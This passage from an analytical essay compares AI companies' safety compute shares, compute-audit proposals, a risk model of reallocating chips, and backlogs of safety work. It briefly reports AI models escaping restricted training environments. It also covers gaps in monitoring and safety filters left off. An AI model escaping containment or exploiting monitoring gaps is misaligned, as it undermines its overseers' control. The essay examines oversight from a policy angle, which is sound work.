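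Outsiders could not check whether safety was the real reason for the pause. 刘 (2026) noted in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some online commenters suspected companies might start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed. These finances fit either explanation, because a delay was expensive but the company would also have benefited from a respectable excuse. The Hugging Face break-in makes the safety explanation more plausible, because it gave OpenAI an obvious problem to fix. It also means that OpenAI, like BP after its Alaskan leaks, was spending on safety after something had gone wrong.

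OpenAI paused training again in late September after another model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

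OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is probably better evidence than the pauses, because the company had already paid to train the model and gave up the release over a test result. Boeing, by contrast, kept its single-sensor design after its test pilot called a simulator result "catastrophic". But OpenAI ran and judged the tests itself, so outsiders don't know how far short the model fell or whether earlier models would have passed.

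### Three percentages of different things

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's two figures of 20% measure different kinds of work and are shares of different totals, so they do not show that OpenAI does more than three times as much for safety.

| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety research | Compute used for AI research and development | One week in July 2026 |
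| OpenAI's promised 20% | Work on controlling superhuman AI | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost | Watching models for dangerous behaviour | Compute used by the monitored work | Estimate from August 2026 |

The monitoring figure, which is a fifth of the compute used by the monitored work, is especially easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave it as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". If a company has 100 units of compute and monitors work that uses 10 of them, the monitoring takes 2 units, or 2% of the total. If the monitored work used all 100 units, monitoring would require another 20, which is a sixth of the new total of 120.

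Monitoring, like inspections at a refinery, grows with the amount of dangerous work. If OpenAI doubled its riskiest training, monitoring would need roughly twice as much computing power, so an increase isn't necessarily a sign of more caution. Safety research is more like an investment, since one discovery can make many later models safer. Anthropic's 6% excludes its safety classifiers, the closest thing it has to OpenAI's monitoring, and including them would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

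### Auditing compute

Proper comparisons would need a common way of counting. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a four-step method, mainly so that governments and rival companies could verify an agreed slowdown in AI development.

1. **Log.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip hours it used, who started it, and the code or data involved.
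2. **Classify.** The company converts different chips to a common unit, and then uses AI and human reviewers to sort research into work that improves capability and work that doesn't. It also estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. **Disclose.** It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
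4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Under this classification, any work that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability research takes 64% of all compute and other research takes 4%. Other research is therefore about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's safety share.

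Random samples could catch large errors but would often miss small ones. If a tenth of the compute in the second group were going to capability research, 30 projects chosen in proportion to their compute would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelling from a short description.

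Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies might cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could, without lying outright, do capability research on outside computers or stretch the definition of research that doesn't improve capability. Using outside computers would be hard to spot, since outsiders already struggle to list all of Anthropic's compute suppliers. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in financial filings.

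They think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure to keep up with rivals would have strong reasons to get around it. With extra measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, because in their example of a company that has slowed down, capability research falls to 20% of compute, a drop auditors could easily see. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to other research in the first example, so an auditor couldn't reliably tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or abandoned it.

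### Should customers or research give up the compute?

A company that decides to do more safety research has to take the chips from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that can take them from either its customers or capability research.

The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Over that period it has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, by which Gan means a permanent loss of human control over AI. He takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and also tries 25%, but neither figure is an estimate of the real risk.

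Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. The pace of capability research depends on the square root of its compute, so halving its share cuts the pace by about 29% at any given moment. The company would still finish only 4.1 months late, because its total compute doubles every six months. Half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half also follows a square root. If *s* is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the company learns at this multiple of its starting rate:

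**½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5)**

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

When customers give up the compute, they get worse service straight away, but new models arrive on schedule. When capability research gives it up, safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually release. The cheaper source depends on how much of those chips customers could use. This table gives the fall in cumulative risk for each unit of service that customers lose:

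| Customers' share of compute after capability research ends | If customers give up compute | If capability research gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5%. Above that, it is better to take the compute from customers.

In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. This raises the safety share to 14.8% of all compute if the company keeps that share constant. The company does better to spend more of the safety compute early, because early discoveries protect against more of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous case.

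The answer changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because cutting a large research budget causes less delay. Gan argues that Anthropic is above this line because, by its accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. This is uncertain, because he also gives a range in which paying customers account for up to 38%, leaving 62%, and some of the remaining compute goes to safety or other uses rather than capability research.

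Gan assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the split, and that the company has no aims of its own. The model represents competitors only through a 12-month limit on delay. Gan also assumes that safety discoveries keep working on stronger models and that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, moving compute into it would reduce the risk by less.

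A real company would also care about revenue, which the model leaves out. Anthropic has large compute bills, so taking chips from customers could put it under more financial pressure. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, however, customers get 51% of the compute, up from about a fifth, so the company might earn more while it slows down. An outsider would need to know the shares given to safety, customers and capabilities development, because a company can raise its safety share by serving customers less and still develop more capable models as fast as before.

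### How much would be enough?

The safety share depends heavily on how a company counts work that makes models both safer and more useful. OpenAI, for example, describes improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, as part of its alignment work. Better scoring could make a model both more honest and more useful. If 6% of a company's research compute goes purely to safety and another 10% goes to work that serves both purposes, the company could truthfully report a safety share of either 6% or 16%.

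Anthropic's strict count is harder to inflate but would work badly as a target. A company that had to reach 10% might move researchers from a project that made its models both safer and more useful to a less valuable one that counted toward the target. Gan finds a related problem in his model, where fixing the shares of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless safety work also improves capability.

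Nobody knows what the right share is. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes, but budgets include salaries as well as compute. Gan's 14.8% of all compute equals about 23% of research compute, which is nearly four times Anthropic's figure, but it depends on assumptions about the risks and the limit on lost service. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post that tried to measure the current share of research, warns that its measure may have little to do with what matters. According to Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe AI can be safely scaled at all. If he is right, no safety share would make further scaling safe.

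AI companies have no equivalent of a utility's authorised spending, and comparing them with each other could mislead, as the comparison that made Texas City's maintenance spending look too high did. To be as safe as its rivals, a company with more dangerous models may need to use a larger share of its computing power for safety.

The share of computing power given to safety is easier to interpret alongside how often safety researchers get the computing power they ask for. A company that gives 3% to safety and meets every reasonable request may be neglecting safety less than one that gives 6% and turns down half of them. The number of refusals can still understate the unmet need, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

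### What would count as a backlog?

At Texas City and PG&E, the most informative records were about specific jobs that managers knew about and hadn't done. An AI company's backlog could include tests that its own policy requires but that it hasn't finished, safeguards that are missing or late, and compute that safety teams asked for and didn't get. A few examples have already become public:

| Type of item | Example | How outsiders found out |
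|---|---|---|
| Unfinished safety review | Reviews of GPT-4 that OpenAI board members found incomplete | Press investigation, about three years later |
| Safeguard not running | Anthropic's bioweapon filters, off for eleven months in chats with contractors | Anthropic's own report |
| Gap in monitoring | OpenAI's failure to monitor all training and use of models with tools | OpenAI's own account, after the Hugging Face break-in |
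| Refused resources | The superalignment team's requests for chips | Anonymous sources and a resignation |

Not all of these are clearly deferred safety spending. Anthropic's filters were off across 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That serious lapse was a deferral only if someone knew about it and delayed fixing it. OpenAI's decision to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest looks more like a deferral, though the company may have thought the rest was safe enough.

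A count of overdue safeguards should also separate cases where the model keeps running from cases where it is paused until the safeguard is ready. In August 2026, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra jobs waiting to move to more secure systems, but it had paused them in the meantime, as a refinery shuts down a unit until repairs are done. The pause delayed the company's work, but it was much less dangerous than leaving the jobs running would have been.

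Some large amounts of unexamined material may also be harmless. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week for further checks, and that people review only about 50 of them. The rest become a backlog only if they accumulate unresolved, which won't happen if automated checks settle them correctly.

Companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether any safety work is overdue. Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. If crossing a threshold triggers new safety duties, an evaluator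 may see a growing backlog even though the company sees nothing overdue because it has decided it hasn't crossed.

METR had access to a lot of private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A list of overdue tests should be easier to publish, because it needn't explain how the company trains its models. Mills reports that some people distrust independent evaluators because of their close ties to the industry, so it would help if evaluators from more than one organisation checked the list.

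A company that writes its own safety policy can shorten its backlog of safety work by dropping a requirement. OpenAI plans to revise its policy to reflect what future models can do, which could make it stricter or looser. Outsiders would need to keep the old version and ask about any requirement missing from the new one.

They can already track public promises. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would publish a technical report on what it had learned "in the coming weeks". That promise sets no date after which the report would clearly be late, just as the 20% promise had no yearly schedule.
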